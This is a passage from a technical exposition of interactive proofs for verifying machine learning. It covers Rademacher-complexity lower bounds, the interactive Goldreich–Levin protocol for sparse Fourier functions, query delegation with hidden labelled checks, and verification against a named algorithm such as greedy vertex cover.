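If the value inside the bars is c, the rule f disagrees with a fraction (1 − c)/2 of the random signs. The complexity ranges from near 0 for a class that can do no better than chance to 1 for a class that can fit any signs perfectly.

For example, suppose again that 100,000 coin-toss labels are spread over 1,000 points that the class shatters. The best rule errs on about 46% of the labels, so the complexity is about 0.08. If P is uniform on only five of these points, each point gets about 20,000 labels, which are almost evenly balanced, and the complexity falls to about 0.006.

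*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives a lower bound in terms of this quantity for testable verification, which requires completeness only when inputs follow a fixed distribution P but requires soundness for every input distribution. Suppose that R_m(F, P) is greater than 4ε for some m of at least C/ε⁴, where C is a constant, so that the class can still fit noise noticeably well on m examples. Then the verifier in every testable protocol for P needs at least order √m examples, provided that δ is a small enough constant.

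When P is uniform on d shattered points, the new theorem gives a weaker lower bound than Mutreja and Shafer's. The Rademacher complexity in this case is about 0.8·√(d/m) for large m, which exceeds 4ε as long as m is below about 0.04·d/ε². The theorem's lower bound is therefore of order √d/ε, which is smaller than their √d/ε² by a factor of 1/ε. The theorem is more useful for input distributions that aren't supported on a shattered set, such as a normal distribution.

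### From verification back to identity testing

The proof reverses the earlier construction, which built verification protocols from identity testers. It starts with a testable protocol and builds a tester for one description, in which the inputs follow P and the labels are coin tosses. The tester must accept if the real population matches this description, and reject if any rule in the class has a loss differing from 1/2 by more than ε.

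As in the proof by Mutreja and Shafer, the tester gives the verifier real examples and simulates what an honest prover would do if the description were true. The tester rejects if the verifier rejects, or if the rule the verifier outputs has a measured loss below 1/2 − ε/4 on a further set of on the order of 1/ε² examples.

If the description is correct, the verifier accepts and its rule has a loss of 1/2. Otherwise, some rule has a loss below 1/2 − ε or above 1/2 + ε. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* assumes that the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, so Opt is below 1/2 − ε in both cases. By soundness, a verifier that runs the protocol with accuracy ε/4 either rejects or outputs a rule with a loss below 1/2 − 3ε/4, in which case the verifier can tell from the measurement that the description is false.

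We still have to show that such a tester needs order √m samples. Suppose we draw m examples that match the description, split them into two groups by tossing a coin for each, and have the tester sample from the first group as if it were the entire population. If the tester takes only a small multiple of √m samples, it will probably never draw the same example twice. Without repeats, its sample looks exactly like fresh data that matches the description, so the tester accepts with probability at least 0.97.

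But some rule in the class usually has error rates that differ by more than 2ε between the two groups, because the coin tosses that divided the examples act as the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity, and the complexity is more than 4ε. At least one group must then differ from the description by more than ε. By symmetry, the first group does so in nearly half of all cases, and the tester has to reject it with probability at least 0.48. The tester can't accept with probability 0.97 and also reject with probability 0.48, so it must take more samples than assumed.

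(One step is still missing. The tester looks at errors, which depend on the labels as well as the inputs, whereas the theorem refers to the Rademacher complexity of the rules themselves. The two complexities are equal here, because multiplying random signs by coin-toss labels gives random signs again.)

### The missing measure

Rademacher complexity also gives an upper bound. A buyer in the testable setting can learn alone from about m examples, where m is the sample size at which R_m(F, P) falls to about ε, so verification never needs more than that. This leaves a range of roughly √m to m examples for verification.

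A sharper analysis of Rademacher complexity alone could not close this gap for proper verifiers, because one class is close to the bottom of the range and another is close to the top. On uniform inputs, unions of k intervals have a Rademacher complexity of order √(k/m), so learning them takes order k examples for a fixed ε, while verification takes only order √k. For the random list of halves, learning takes at most order d·log d examples. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues uses completeness only for uniform inputs, so its lower bound of order d also holds for testable verification.

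*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* lists as an open problem exactly how many samples identity testing against a class requires. Any answer would have to cover ordinary identity testing, where the class contains every possible rule. The number of samples needed in that case is known, and it depends on the description in a complicated way. One characterization uses (Σ pᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2), where the pᵢ are the probabilities in the description, after some adjustments for the largest and smallest of them. This equals √N for a uniform description of N outcomes, but it is much smaller if a few outcomes have nearly all the probability. A general characterization would have to account for both the description and the limits on what the class can distinguish.

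## Verifying with random examples what was learned with queries

A verifier can use a weaker kind of data than the learner, as well as less of it. Suppose a laboratory can build a yeast strain with any combination of 100 gene deletions and observe whether it grows, while its customer has results only for strains with random combinations. The laboratory can make membership queries, while the customer has only random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a protocol that lets such a customer obtain a near-optimal prediction rule for a class that the customer probably couldn't learn alone in a reasonable time.

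### Parities and Fourier coefficients

An input x is now a string of n bits, all 2^n strings are equally likely, and a function f gives each string a label of +1 or −1. For a set S of bit positions, the *parity* χ_S(x) is +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The *Fourier coefficient* of f at S measures how well this parity predicts f:

f̂(S) = P(f(x) = χ_S(x)) − P(f(x) ≠ χ_S(x)).

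A parity with a coefficient of 0 does no better than chance, and one with a coefficient of −1 is always wrong, so its negation is always right.

For example, let f be the majority of three bits, with the label −1 if at least two of them are 1. The parity of the first bit alone matches f on six of the eight strings, so its coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. The second and third bits have the same coefficient. The parity of all three bits matches only on 000 and 111, so its coefficient is −1/2. The other four coefficients are 0. Every function is the sum of its parities, each multiplied by its coefficient, so

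f = ½·χ_{1} + ½·χ_{2} + ½·χ_{3} − ½·χ_{1,2,3}.

On the string 100, the four parities are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the formula gives −½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 1. This is correct because most of the bits are 0.

A function is *t-sparse* if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero, so the majority of three bits is 4-sparse. A decision tree that reads at most k bits of each input is 4^k-sparse, however large n is.

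The squares of the coefficients of f add up to 1 (Parseval's identity), so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have a size of τ or more. For τ = 0.1 and n = 100, that is at most 100 out of more than 10³⁰ coefficients.

The class in this protocol consists of all t-sparse functions, including those whose values are not just +1 and −1. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore measure loss by the average squared error, which Parseval's identity turns into a sum over coefficients:

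L(h) = E[(h(x) − f(x))²] = Σ (ĥ(S) − f̂(S))².

The best t-sparse function keeps the t largest coefficients of f, and Opt is the sum of the squares of the rest. For the majority of three bits and t = 3, Opt is 1/4.

It is easy to estimate any one coefficient from random examples, but hard to find which of the 2^n coefficients are large. To estimate a coefficient, the learner averages f(x)·χ_S(x) over the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,952 examples give the coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

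### Noisy parities

Suppose first that f is exactly a parity χ_S. With queries, a learner can take any string, flip bit i and see whether the label changes. It changes exactly when i is in S, so the learner can find S with n + 1 queries. If f agrees with the parity on only 90% of strings, a comparison that starts from a random string is still right at least 80% of the time, so the learner can decide whether i is in S by majority vote over several random strings.

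An exact parity is also easy to find from random examples. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 on which positions belong to S, and slightly more than n examples usually determine S. Gaussian elimination solves m such equations in d unknowns in on the order of md² steps (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026).

This method fails when there is noise, because Gaussian elimination adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If each equation is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 50 of them is right with probability about 50.0007%. Order n examples still contain enough information to identify S, but the obvious way to find S is to try all 2^n parities. The *learning parity with noise* (LPN) assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random S from such examples.

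In LPN, each example has its own random error, whereas here f gives every string a fixed label. The difference doesn't help a learner with random examples. When n = 100, a sample of any realistic size almost never contains the same string twice, so the learner can't tell independent errors from a function that permanently reverses a random tenth of a parity's labels. That function has a coefficient of about 0.8 at S, so a fast method for finding large coefficients from random examples would also solve LPN quickly.

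The assumption still stood in the second half of 2026. In April, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) described LPN as widely conjectured to be hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong, and reported that the best algorithms for that case are far from polynomial time. In August, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relied on the assumption to prove a hardness result. AI systems settled many open problems in theoretical computer science that autumn, but as of October 7, the index of OpenAI's results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed no algorithm for LPN.

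Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The claimed algorithm takes subexponential time, which can still be much more than polynomial. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider doesn't judge whether the proof is correct, but calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a slightly subexponential algorithm for LPN more than twenty years ago, and the assumption that LPN is hard rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

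### How the Goldreich–Levin algorithm splits the coefficients

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm of 1989 uses queries to find every large coefficient, even if its parity matches f only slightly more than half of the time. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as a search through a binary tree. The algorithm starts with all 2^n sets in one group, splits them by whether they contain position 1, then splits both groups by position 2, and so on.

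The *weight* of a group is the sum of the squares of its coefficients. A group that contains a coefficient of size τ has weight at least τ², so the algorithm estimates the weight of each group and discards those at or below τ²/4. The weights at each level add up to 1, so at most order 1/τ² groups remain. After n levels, each remaining group is a single set, and the algorithm has examined order n/τ² groups instead of 2^n.

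The algorithm can estimate a group's weight without knowing any of the coefficients. For the majority of three bits, the sets that contain position 1 and have nonzero coefficients are {1} and {1, 2, 3}, so their group has a weight of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This equals the probability that flipping the first bit of a random string changes the label. The flip changes the majority exactly when the other two bits differ, which happens half the time. At deeper levels, the algorithm compares strings with different beginnings but the same ending. It can easily request such pairs with queries, but they almost never occur among random examples.

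### Hiding known answers among the questions

The prover could run this algorithm and send the verifier a list of the large coefficients. The verifier can check each coefficient on the list, but it also has to know that none is missing. Parseval's identity helps only if the squares of the listed coefficients add up to nearly 1. If they add up to 0.64, the remaining 0.36 could come from a single omitted coefficient of 0.6 or from millions of tiny ones that no sparse function can capture.

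Goldwasser and colleagues instead have the verifier run the search itself and ask the prover only for labels. Their *interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol* uses a version of the algorithm that guesses a parity's values on a small set of strings rather than splitting groups. The protocol repeats the following round many times.

1. The verifier takes m new random examples, picks a secret random position i* and flips bit i* in each example's string. Adding the flipped strings together modulo 2, in every possible combination, produces a set H of up to 2^m strings. The verifier sends the prover a randomly chosen basis of H, which is a minimal set of strings that generates H in this way.
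2. For every string in H and every position i from 1 to n, the prover flips bit i of the string and sends the label of the result.
3. The verifier looks up its own examples among the answers and rejects if any label is wrong.
4. The verifier uses the answers to compute a list of sets that may have large coefficients.

Step 3 works because flipping bit i* a second time restores the original examples. Suppose that n = 3, the verifier's examples are 101 and 011, and i* is 3. The flipped strings are 100 and 010, so H consists of 000, 100, 010 and 110. When the prover flips the third bit of each string in H, it has to label 001, 101, 011 and 111, which include both examples. The prover sees only H, which in a realistic case is a random collection of strings whatever i* is, so the prover can't tell from it where the known answers are.

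In step 4, the verifier looks for a set S with a large coefficient. The values of χ_S on the m basis strings determine its values on all of H, because the parity of a sum is the product of the parities. The verifier doesn't know these m values, so it tries all 2^m possibilities. The right one gives it χ_S(z) for every z in H. It compares χ_S(z) with the prover's label for z with bit i flipped. If f agrees with χ_S at the flipped string, the two values differ exactly when i is in S. For a coefficient of 0.1, f agrees with χ_S on 55% of all strings, so a majority vote over H correctly determines whether each i is in S if H is large enough.

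The protocol sets m to about log₂(40n/τ⁴). For n = 100 and τ = 0.1, m is only 26, but H contains 67 million strings. The vote fails for a given large coefficient with probability at most τ²/4. There are at most 1/τ² large coefficients, so the chance of missing any is at most 1/4. The chance that some of the examples are sums of others is also at most 1/4, so a round finds all the large coefficients with probability at least 1/2. Wrong guesses add useless sets to the list, but these do no harm.

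### The chance of catching a lie

The vote still gives the right answer if the prover lies about at most a fraction τ/4 of the labels for each position, because the parity matches f on at least a fraction 1/2 + τ/2 of strings. To make the verifier miss a large coefficient, a dishonest prover generally has to lie about more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels for at least one position i.

The verifier chose that position as i* with probability 1/n. If it did, each of its examples is equally likely to be any of the strings the prover labeled for position i, so an example exposes a lie with probability greater than τ/4. Each round therefore catches such a prover with probability at least

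(1/n) · (τ/4) = τ/(4n).

In the example, this chance is only 1 in 4,000. The proof treats the verifier's 26 examples as if there were only one. If we treat the examples as independent, the verifier catches a lie about half the time when i* is the right position, which raises the chance per round to about 1 in 200.

The proved rate requires 17,293 rounds for δ = 0.05. If the prover lies too much in all but at most four of them, it escapes detection with probability at most (1 − 1/4,000)^17,289, or about 1.3%. If it is honest enough in five or more rounds, each of these finds all the large coefficients with probability at least 1/2, so the probability that they all fail is at most 1/32. The verifier can run all the rounds in parallel, so it and the prover exchange only two messages.

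The verifier uses about 450,000 random examples in total. The honest prover has to answer 116 trillion queries, so the laboratory would have to test that many yeast strains. In general, the verifier needs on the order of (n/τ)·log(n/τ)·log(1/δ) examples to compile the list, and the prover needs on the order of (n³/τ⁵)·log(1/δ) queries. Both numbers are polynomial, but the second is impractically large for physical experiments.

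### From the list to a prediction rule

Once the verifier has a list, it no longer needs the prover. It uses its own random examples to estimate the coefficient of every set on the list, then outputs the sum of the listed parities, each multiplied by its estimated coefficient. If a set doesn't belong on the list, its estimate will be close to zero.

The loss of this rule exceeds Opt for two reasons. First, the estimates are slightly off, but the verifier makes them accurate enough that the squared errors sum to at most ε/8. Second, the list may lack some of the t largest coefficients, but only those smaller than τ, which contribute at most tτ². The protocol sets τ = ε/(4t), so the total excess is well below ε.

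This τ is much smaller than the argument requires. For t = 4 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.00625, although τ = 0.11 would keep the excess below ε. Since the number of queries the prover makes grows as 1/τ⁵, the larger value would reduce it by a factor of almost two million.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this protocol PAC-verifies the class of t-sparse functions. The time and data that both parties need are polynomial in n, t, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The result has several limits:

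- The inputs must be uniform. Otherwise the verifier's random examples would look different from the other questions, and a dishonest prover could answer just those correctly.
- Each string must have one fixed label. If a tenth of the verifier's labels were random errors, its checks would reject an honest prover almost at once.
- The verifier is improper, because its rule contains every parity on the list and there may be far more than t of them.
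- The guarantee concerns squared error. A buyer who needs a yes-or-no answer can use the sign of the rule, which is wrong with probability at most L(h), but this bound can be weak. If a single parity matches 90% of the labels, Opt for t = 1 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even though the parity itself errs on only 10% of strings. In that case the verifier should output the parity with the largest estimated coefficient.

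### Removing the dependence on n

The number of examples in this protocol grows with n because the verifier must determine whether each position belongs to S. Gur and colleagues leave that work to the prover. Their verifier finds the t largest coefficients, up to an error of ε, using a number of random examples that is polynomial in t/ε and independent of n. A constant number of examples is enough to find a parity whose coefficient is within a small constant of the largest. A learner without a prover would need more queries as n grows, because specifying the set takes n bits.

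The verifier divides the coefficients into groups at random. It picks s random sets of positions, R₁, …, R_s, and sorts each coefficient by whether its set S shares an even or odd number of positions with each of them. This creates 2^s groups, and two different coefficients land in the same group with probability 2^(−s). For τ = 0.1, there are at most 100 large coefficients, which form at most 4,950 pairs. With s = 20 there are about a million groups, so the chance that even one of these pairs shares a group is below 0.5%.

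The verifier then needs the size of the largest coefficient in each group. It can't determine this from the group's weight, because 900 coefficients of 0.01 have the same weight as a single coefficient of 0.3. Gur and colleagues add fourth powers instead of squares and take the fourth root of the total. This gives 0.3 for the single coefficient but about 0.055 for the 900 small ones. The verifier can estimate the sum of fourth powers by multiplying the labels of four strings and averaging many such products. Three of the strings are random, and the fourth is their sum plus a random combination of the R's (written as bit strings).

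This tells the verifier how large the biggest coefficients are, but not which sets they belong to. The prover, which has run the ordinary Goldreich–Levin algorithm, supplies the sets. The verifier estimates each set's coefficient and compares it with the largest coefficient in its group. If the prover has replaced a large coefficient with a small one, the two numbers won't match.

The verifier described so far needs queries. To use random examples instead, it chooses all Q questions before seeing any answers. It puts one of its own examples at a random position among the questions, generates the others to fit around that example, and sends them all to the prover. Each question on its own is uniformly distributed, so the prover can't tell which answer the verifier already knows. A prover that lies once goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q, so order Q repetitions catch it with high probability.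 Gur and colleagues bound the total number of random examples by order Q².

The conversion works for other protocols if the verifier can choose its questions before seeing any answers and can build them around a given example, and if each question has the same distribution as a random example. Researchers have also used hidden checks to use fewer labels, and have adapted PAC verification to quantum learners.

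### Rules that depend on few bits

A *k-junta* is a function that depends on only k of the n bits, and the learner doesn't know which ones. For example, whether a yeast strain grows might depend on only 10 of its 6,000 genes. For uniform inputs, Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier needs 2^k·poly(k/ε) random examples, where poly(k/ε) is a polynomial in k/ε. The honest prover needs up to order k·2^k·log(n)/ε².

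In this protocol, the verifier estimates Opt with a *tolerant tester*, which can tell whether Opt is slightly below or slightly above a given value without finding a good rule. The verifier uses the tester in a binary search until it knows Opt to within about ε, then measures the loss of the prover's rule and compares it with that estimate. The tester requires queries, which the verifier again replaces with questions to the prover and a hidden example.

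For fixed k and ε, the size of the verifier's sample does not depend on the number of bits, n, while the VC dimension d of the class grows with log n. Even the rules that copy a single bit can shatter about log₂ n strings. The protocol is therefore not subject to Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε², and Gur and colleagues attribute this to the fixed labels and the uniform inputs. However, the protocol saves only a factor of order log n in examples, and n must be large enough for this saving to outweigh the polynomial in k/ε.

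### Circuits with XOR gates

Gur and colleagues also give a protocol for AC⁰[2], the class of functions computed by polynomial-size circuits with a constant number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, which can take any number of inputs. A single XOR gate computes a parity, so the class includes all parities. An algorithm that learned the class agnostically from random examples in quasi-polynomial time (a little more than polynomial, such as n^(log n)) would therefore solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time. Whether the class can be learned from random examples in that time is a long-standing open problem, even when some function in it fits the labels perfectly.

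If the prover can make queries, quasi-polynomially many random examples are enough for the verifier, and both parties run in quasi-polynomial time. The loss of the verifier's rule is at most Opt times a power of log n.

The protocol builds on a query-based learner that Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues published in 2017. That learner applies f to many overlapping selections of bits from a short random string, which produces a much longer string of labels. If f is close to a small AC⁰[2] circuit, the long string also has a simple structure, and an efficient test can distinguish it from a truly random string. Nisan and Wigderson's procedure turns any such test into a circuit that predicts f slightly better than chance.

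The procedure queries labels in blocks, fixing some of the bits at random and querying every way of filling in the rest. Gur and colleagues show that the verifier can place one of its random examples in the short string so that it appears in a random block, and that the prover can't distinguish it from the other queries.

A prediction slightly better than chance isn't enough, so the 2017 learner first replaces f with a harder function that combines the labels of several strings. The right number of strings depends on Opt, which the verifier doesn't know, so the verifier runs the protocol for several guesses and selects a good rule from the results.

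The factor in front of Opt makes the guarantee weak for most noisy data. For n = 1,000, (log₂ n)² is about 100, so with a factor of that size the bound would be worse than guessing unless Opt were below 0.5%. The theorem also assumes that Opt is at least about 1/n^(log n). Gur and colleagues leave open whether the algebraic structure of these circuits could give the usual guarantee of Opt + ε.

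## Saving labels and computing time

A hospital may have millions of scans on file, but a radiologist has to read each one to label it. In this situation, a verifier can use many unlabelled inputs and save labels by hiding examples with known labels among its questions to the prover, as in the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues call this *query delegation*.

The method requires that each input x have one correct label, f(x), and that the prover be able to find the label of any input the verifier sends.

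### Query delegation

The simplest version has four steps.

1. The verifier draws k labelled examples and a much larger number of unlabelled inputs. It shuffles all the inputs together and sends them to the prover without labels.
2. The prover labels every input and sends back the labels.
3. The verifier compares the prover's labels with its own on the k examples, and rejects if any of them differ.
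4. Otherwise, the verifier takes the whole set with the prover's labels and outputs the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on it.

The verifier labels k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε examples itself, rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 148, whatever the VC dimension d. With d = 1,000 and ignoring constants, the hospital sends 1.6 million scans to a labelling company, and its own radiologist reads 148 of them. To learn alone, the hospital would need labels for 100,000 scans. It sends more than that because the proof works only if every rule's error rate on the set is within ε/4 of its true loss.

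All the inputs come from the same population, so the prover can't tell which labels the verifier already knows. This holds for any population, whereas the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol requires uniform inputs.

A dishonest prover that mislabels 1% of the scans still has a 23% chance of passing all 148 checks. If it mislabels more than 2.5% (ε/4), its chance of passing is below 2.5%. The verifier therefore has to learn from labels that may contain a small share of errors, placed wherever they do the most harm.

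Choosing the rule with the fewest errors still works when a small fraction of the labels are false. False labels on a fraction ε/4 of the set change any rule's error rate by at most ε/4. The chosen rule can therefore look better than it is by ε/4, and the best rule worse by the same amount, so the chosen rule's error rate on the true labels is at most ε/2 above the best rule's. Each rule's error rate on the set can also differ from its error rate on the population by at most ε/4, which adds up to ε/2 for the two rules and brings the total to ε.

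In general, the verifier needs at least about 1/ε labelled examples. *Refereed Learning* (2025) proves this for some classes even when two competing provers advise the verifier. Suppose two rules differ on only one input, which comes up with probability slightly above ε, and one of the rules is always right. A dishonest prover can behave as if the other rule were right. The verifier can refute the prover only with a labelled example of that input, which takes about 1/ε draws to find.

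*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies spot checks of this kind outside classification, to estimating how much individual training examples influence a model. The verifier asks the prover for the function evaluations that one step of the check requires, and repeats a small random share of them itself. This is enough because that step tolerates a few undetected errors, and it reduces the verifier's work from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε².

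### Shorter messages

Sending 1.6 million scans takes a lot of communication. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the verifier can compress them with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short random seed into a long sequence of random-looking strings.

For example, suppose the verifier's secret example is 101 and a seed expands to 011 and 110. To hide the example in the second of three places, the verifier adds 011 to 101 modulo 2, which gives 110, and sends this string with the seed. The prover starts from 110 and adds the seed's strings one after the other, which produces 110, 101 and 011. Because the secret example is uniformly random, the starting string is also uniformly random whichever place the verifier chose, so the prover learns nothing about where the example is.

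The verifier sends one such message for each of its 148 examples, and each message expands to about 10,800 inputs. Even a prover that can tell the generator's output from true randomness gets no advantage, because the place stays hidden. The generator therefore only has to be good enough for the learning algorithm to succeed on its output.

A third version needs just one message, from the prover. It assumes a public source of random inputs that neither party controls. The prover labels these inputs and publishes the labels, which take up 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, in the example. Anyone can later pick 148 of the inputs at random, find out their correct labels and compare them with the published ones. Because the inputs are already fixed, this verifier needs queries instead of random examples.

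### Handing over the search

In all three versions the prover's work is light, since it only labels inputs. The verifier has to search the class for the rule with the fewest errors, on a larger set than it would use if it learned alone. The whole protocol is efficient only if the class has a fast algorithm for this search. Unions of intervals do, because dynamic programming finds the best one. For parities, a fast search would break the LPN assumption. (The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol avoids this problem by asking about carefully related inputs, which make the search easy.)

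Gur and colleagues give a protocol that leaves the search to the prover instead. In its basic form it doesn't save any data:

1. The verifier draws as many labelled examples as a learner would need, which is order (d + log 1/δ)/ε², and sends them to the prover, labels included.
2. The prover replies with a rule from the class. It claims that no rule in the class has an error rate on these examples that is lower by more than ε/2.
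3. The prover proves this claim, and the verifier outputs the rule if the proof is valid.

Letting the seller see the test questions in advance does no harm here, because the rule must belong to the class and the sample is large enough to estimate the error of every rule in the class accurately at once. Normally, a seller who sees the questions can prepare a model that gets only those right.

The claim in step 2 is about a computation that the verifier could carry out in principle. A very large circuit could run every rule on every example in parallel, count the errors and compare the proposed rule with the best one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had developed an interactive proof for computations like this, with many operations but few successive layers. The verifier works backwards from the circuit's output, using random questions to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the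 one before it. It can check the last claim directly against the input, which here is its own data. One run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that five runs all miss it is at most about 3%.

For example, suppose a trait depends on 3 of 1,000 genes. The class has at most 42.5 billion rules, so its VC dimension is at most 35. Ignoring constants, the verifier needs 3,500 examples. An exhaustive search that applied every rule to every example would take about 150 trillion steps. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the amount of data and as a polynomial in the logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 35 here, while the honest prover's work is polynomial in the number of rules itself.

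A zero-knowledge proof of training also shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly, but the seller chooses the data. In this protocol the verifier collects the data, so a rule that is nearly the best on the sample is also nearly the best for the population. The verifier has to collect as large a sample as a learner would need, so it saves only computing time.

Other protocols can use the same kind of delegation. Mutreja and Shafer observe that a verifier can always delegate most of its computing with standard techniques. If a class has a fast learning algorithm, the prover may also be able to avoid the exhaustive search by running that algorithm and proving that it did so correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest combining query delegation with such proofs, but don't work out a protocol.

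### Saving both, and why the model becomes trivial

Gur and colleagues combine the two. Their verifier hides q = 8·ln(2/δ)/ε labelled examples among unlabelled inputs, or 296 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The prover labels everything and proposes a rule, and the verifier checks the prover's labels against the ones it already has. The prover then proves that, on the labels it supplied, its rule is within ε/4 of the best in the class. The verifier needs twice as many labelled examples as in query delegation because the prover's rule may be slightly worse than the best, which leaves less room for false labels.

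| Protocol | Verifier's labelled examples | Who searches the class | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query delegation | order log(1/δ)/ε | verifier | proportional to the number of inputs |
| Proof on the verifier's sample | order (d + log 1/δ)/ε² | prover | polynomial in the number of rules |
| Both combined | order log(1/δ)/ε | prover | polynomial in the number of rules |

The combined protocol works for every finite class of circuits and every distribution of inputs, and the verifier is proper. Gur and colleagues apply it to the class of all circuits up to a given polynomial size. The verifier runs in polynomial time and uses order 1/ε labelled examples for a fixed δ, but the honest prover takes exponential time.

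They conclude that the model becomes trivial if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, because every finite class then needs the same small number of labels, regardless of its VC dimension or any other feature. This is why they, like Goldwasser and colleagues, concentrate on doubly efficient protocols.

Double efficiency is impossible for polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which standard cryptography relies on). In that case, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, even with queries and even when some circuit fits the labels perfectly. But an efficient verifier and an efficient honest prover would together form such an algorithm, since one party could run both programs. The same reasoning applies to any class, so a doubly efficient protocol can reduce the labels or computing time the verifier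 needs only when the two parties could learn the class efficiently by pooling their data.

This obstacle doesn't apply to small classes. For rules that depend on k of n bits, the honest prover's time is polynomial in n^k and 2^(2^k), so the combined protocol is doubly efficient for any fixed k. It also works for every input distribution, unlike the junta protocol that needs uniform inputs. In practice, k has to be very small, because 2^(2^k) exceeds 10³⁰⁸ for k = 10.

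### Fixed labels and random labels

These results seem to contradict Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of order √d/ε², which holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the whole distribution. For a class of VC dimension 10¹² and ε = 0.1, the verifier needs at least 499,700 labelled examples under their theorem, but only 296 in the combined protocol.

The difference arises because the lower bound allows the label to be random even when x is known, as Gur and colleagues point out. If each of the d shattered points had one fixed label, some rule in the class would match all of them and Opt would be 0. The noise population, where Opt is 1/2, could not arise on these points. The unlabelled inputs don't explain the difference, because x is uniform on a known set of points in the populations behind the lower bound, so the verifier could generate as many unlabelled inputs as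 it liked.

Query delegation fails when labels are random. Suppose each reading of a scan has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Even if the company sends the correct diagnosis for every scan, it will match all 148 of the hospital's labels only about once in six million attempts, so the hospital will almost certainly reject an honest prover.

The verifier doesn't know how much disagreement to allow. If the labels on the shattered points are pure noise, an honest prover's labels agree with the verifier's only half of the time, so the verifier has to accept 50% disagreement. But if every point has one fixed label, a dishonest prover can send labels chosen by coin toss, which also agree half of the time. If the verifier accepts them, it will output a rule with a loss of about 1/2, although Opt is 0. Telling these two cases apart requires order √d examples, which gives the lower bound.

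If the verifier knew that every label had exactly a 10% chance of being wrong, it could expect an honest prover to agree with 90% of the verifier's labels and treat any shortfall as evidence of lying. On the order of 1/ε² labelled examples would be enough to measure the shortfall, whatever the VC dimension.

The condition of fixed labels can also be met when two patients with identical symptoms have different outcomes. If x includes a patient number, each x has only one outcome, and the rules in the class can ignore the number. Query delegation then works as long as the company can look up what happened to the specific patients on the hospital's list. It fails if the company can only produce a new, independent judgment, such as a second radiologist's reading of the same scan.

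Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound for the random list of halves needs a different explanation, because every label there is 1 rather than random. The bound is on the number of inputs. A shop that may stock only certain selections of products already knows every label but doesn't know which products customers ask for. Query delegation saves it nothing, because as the verifier, it still has to observe at least as many customers as it would to learn alone.

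## Verifying the outcome of a statistical query algorithm

The protocols so far compare the verifier's rule with the best rule in a class, a benchmark that many popular training methods can't provably meet. Under Mutreja and Shafer's definition, the two parties name a training algorithm in advance, and the verifier's output must be at most ε worse than what that algorithm achieves on average.

### A named algorithm as the benchmark

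The new definition applies to more than classification. The population D can consist of any kind of object, with or without labels, and the output h can be a clustering, a set of locations or anything else. The loss L_D(h) can be any number between 0 and 1 that depends on D and h. If h_A is the output of the named algorithm A, the benchmark is

Opt_A = E[L_D(h_A)],

where the average is over A's random choices and the data it receives. Completeness and soundness are the same as before, with Opt_A in place of Opt.

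Mutreja and Shafer considered but rejected using the loss of the prover's actual run as the benchmark. The verifier has too little data to run A and has no access to the examples that A used, so it can't determine how well any particular run went.

The average loss can be a harder benchmark to meet than the loss of a single run. Suppose A gets stuck in 40% of its runs, with a loss of 0.5, and has a loss of 0.1 in the rest, for an average of 0.26. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the verifier must reach a loss of at most 0.31 with 95% probability when the prover is honest. A does so in only 60% of its runs, so the protocol has to do more than check one run.

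The guarantee is of little use if A is a poor algorithm, because the verifier may accept a poor result even though much better ones exist. The buyer needs some other reason to trust A, such as its record on similar tasks.

### Covering a network

A network problem illustrates the new benchmark. Suppose a company wants to monitor every link in a network of n devices by installing software on as few devices as possible. Software on the device at either end of a link can monitor that link. The company doesn't know the network, but it can observe links drawn uniformly at random. A set of devices that includes at least one end of every link is called a *vertex cover*.

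Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, even with a complete map of the network. A greedy algorithm finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest. It goes through the links in a fixed order, selects each link that shares no device with those already selected, and outputs both devices of every selected link. These devices cover the network because every skipped link shares a device with a selected one. The selected links have no devices in common, so any cover needs a separate device for each of them, and the greedy cover uses two.

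No fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor. Khot and Regev derived this from the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption about how hard it is to approximate certain optimization problems. OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a factor of 1.99 would therefore imply P = NP. If the benchmark were the smallest cover, an honest prover might have no practical way to meet it.

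Mutreja and Shafer use the greedy algorithm as the benchmark instead. They define the loss of a set of devices as the fraction of all n devices in the set if it leaves at most 1% of the links uncovered, and as 1 otherwise.

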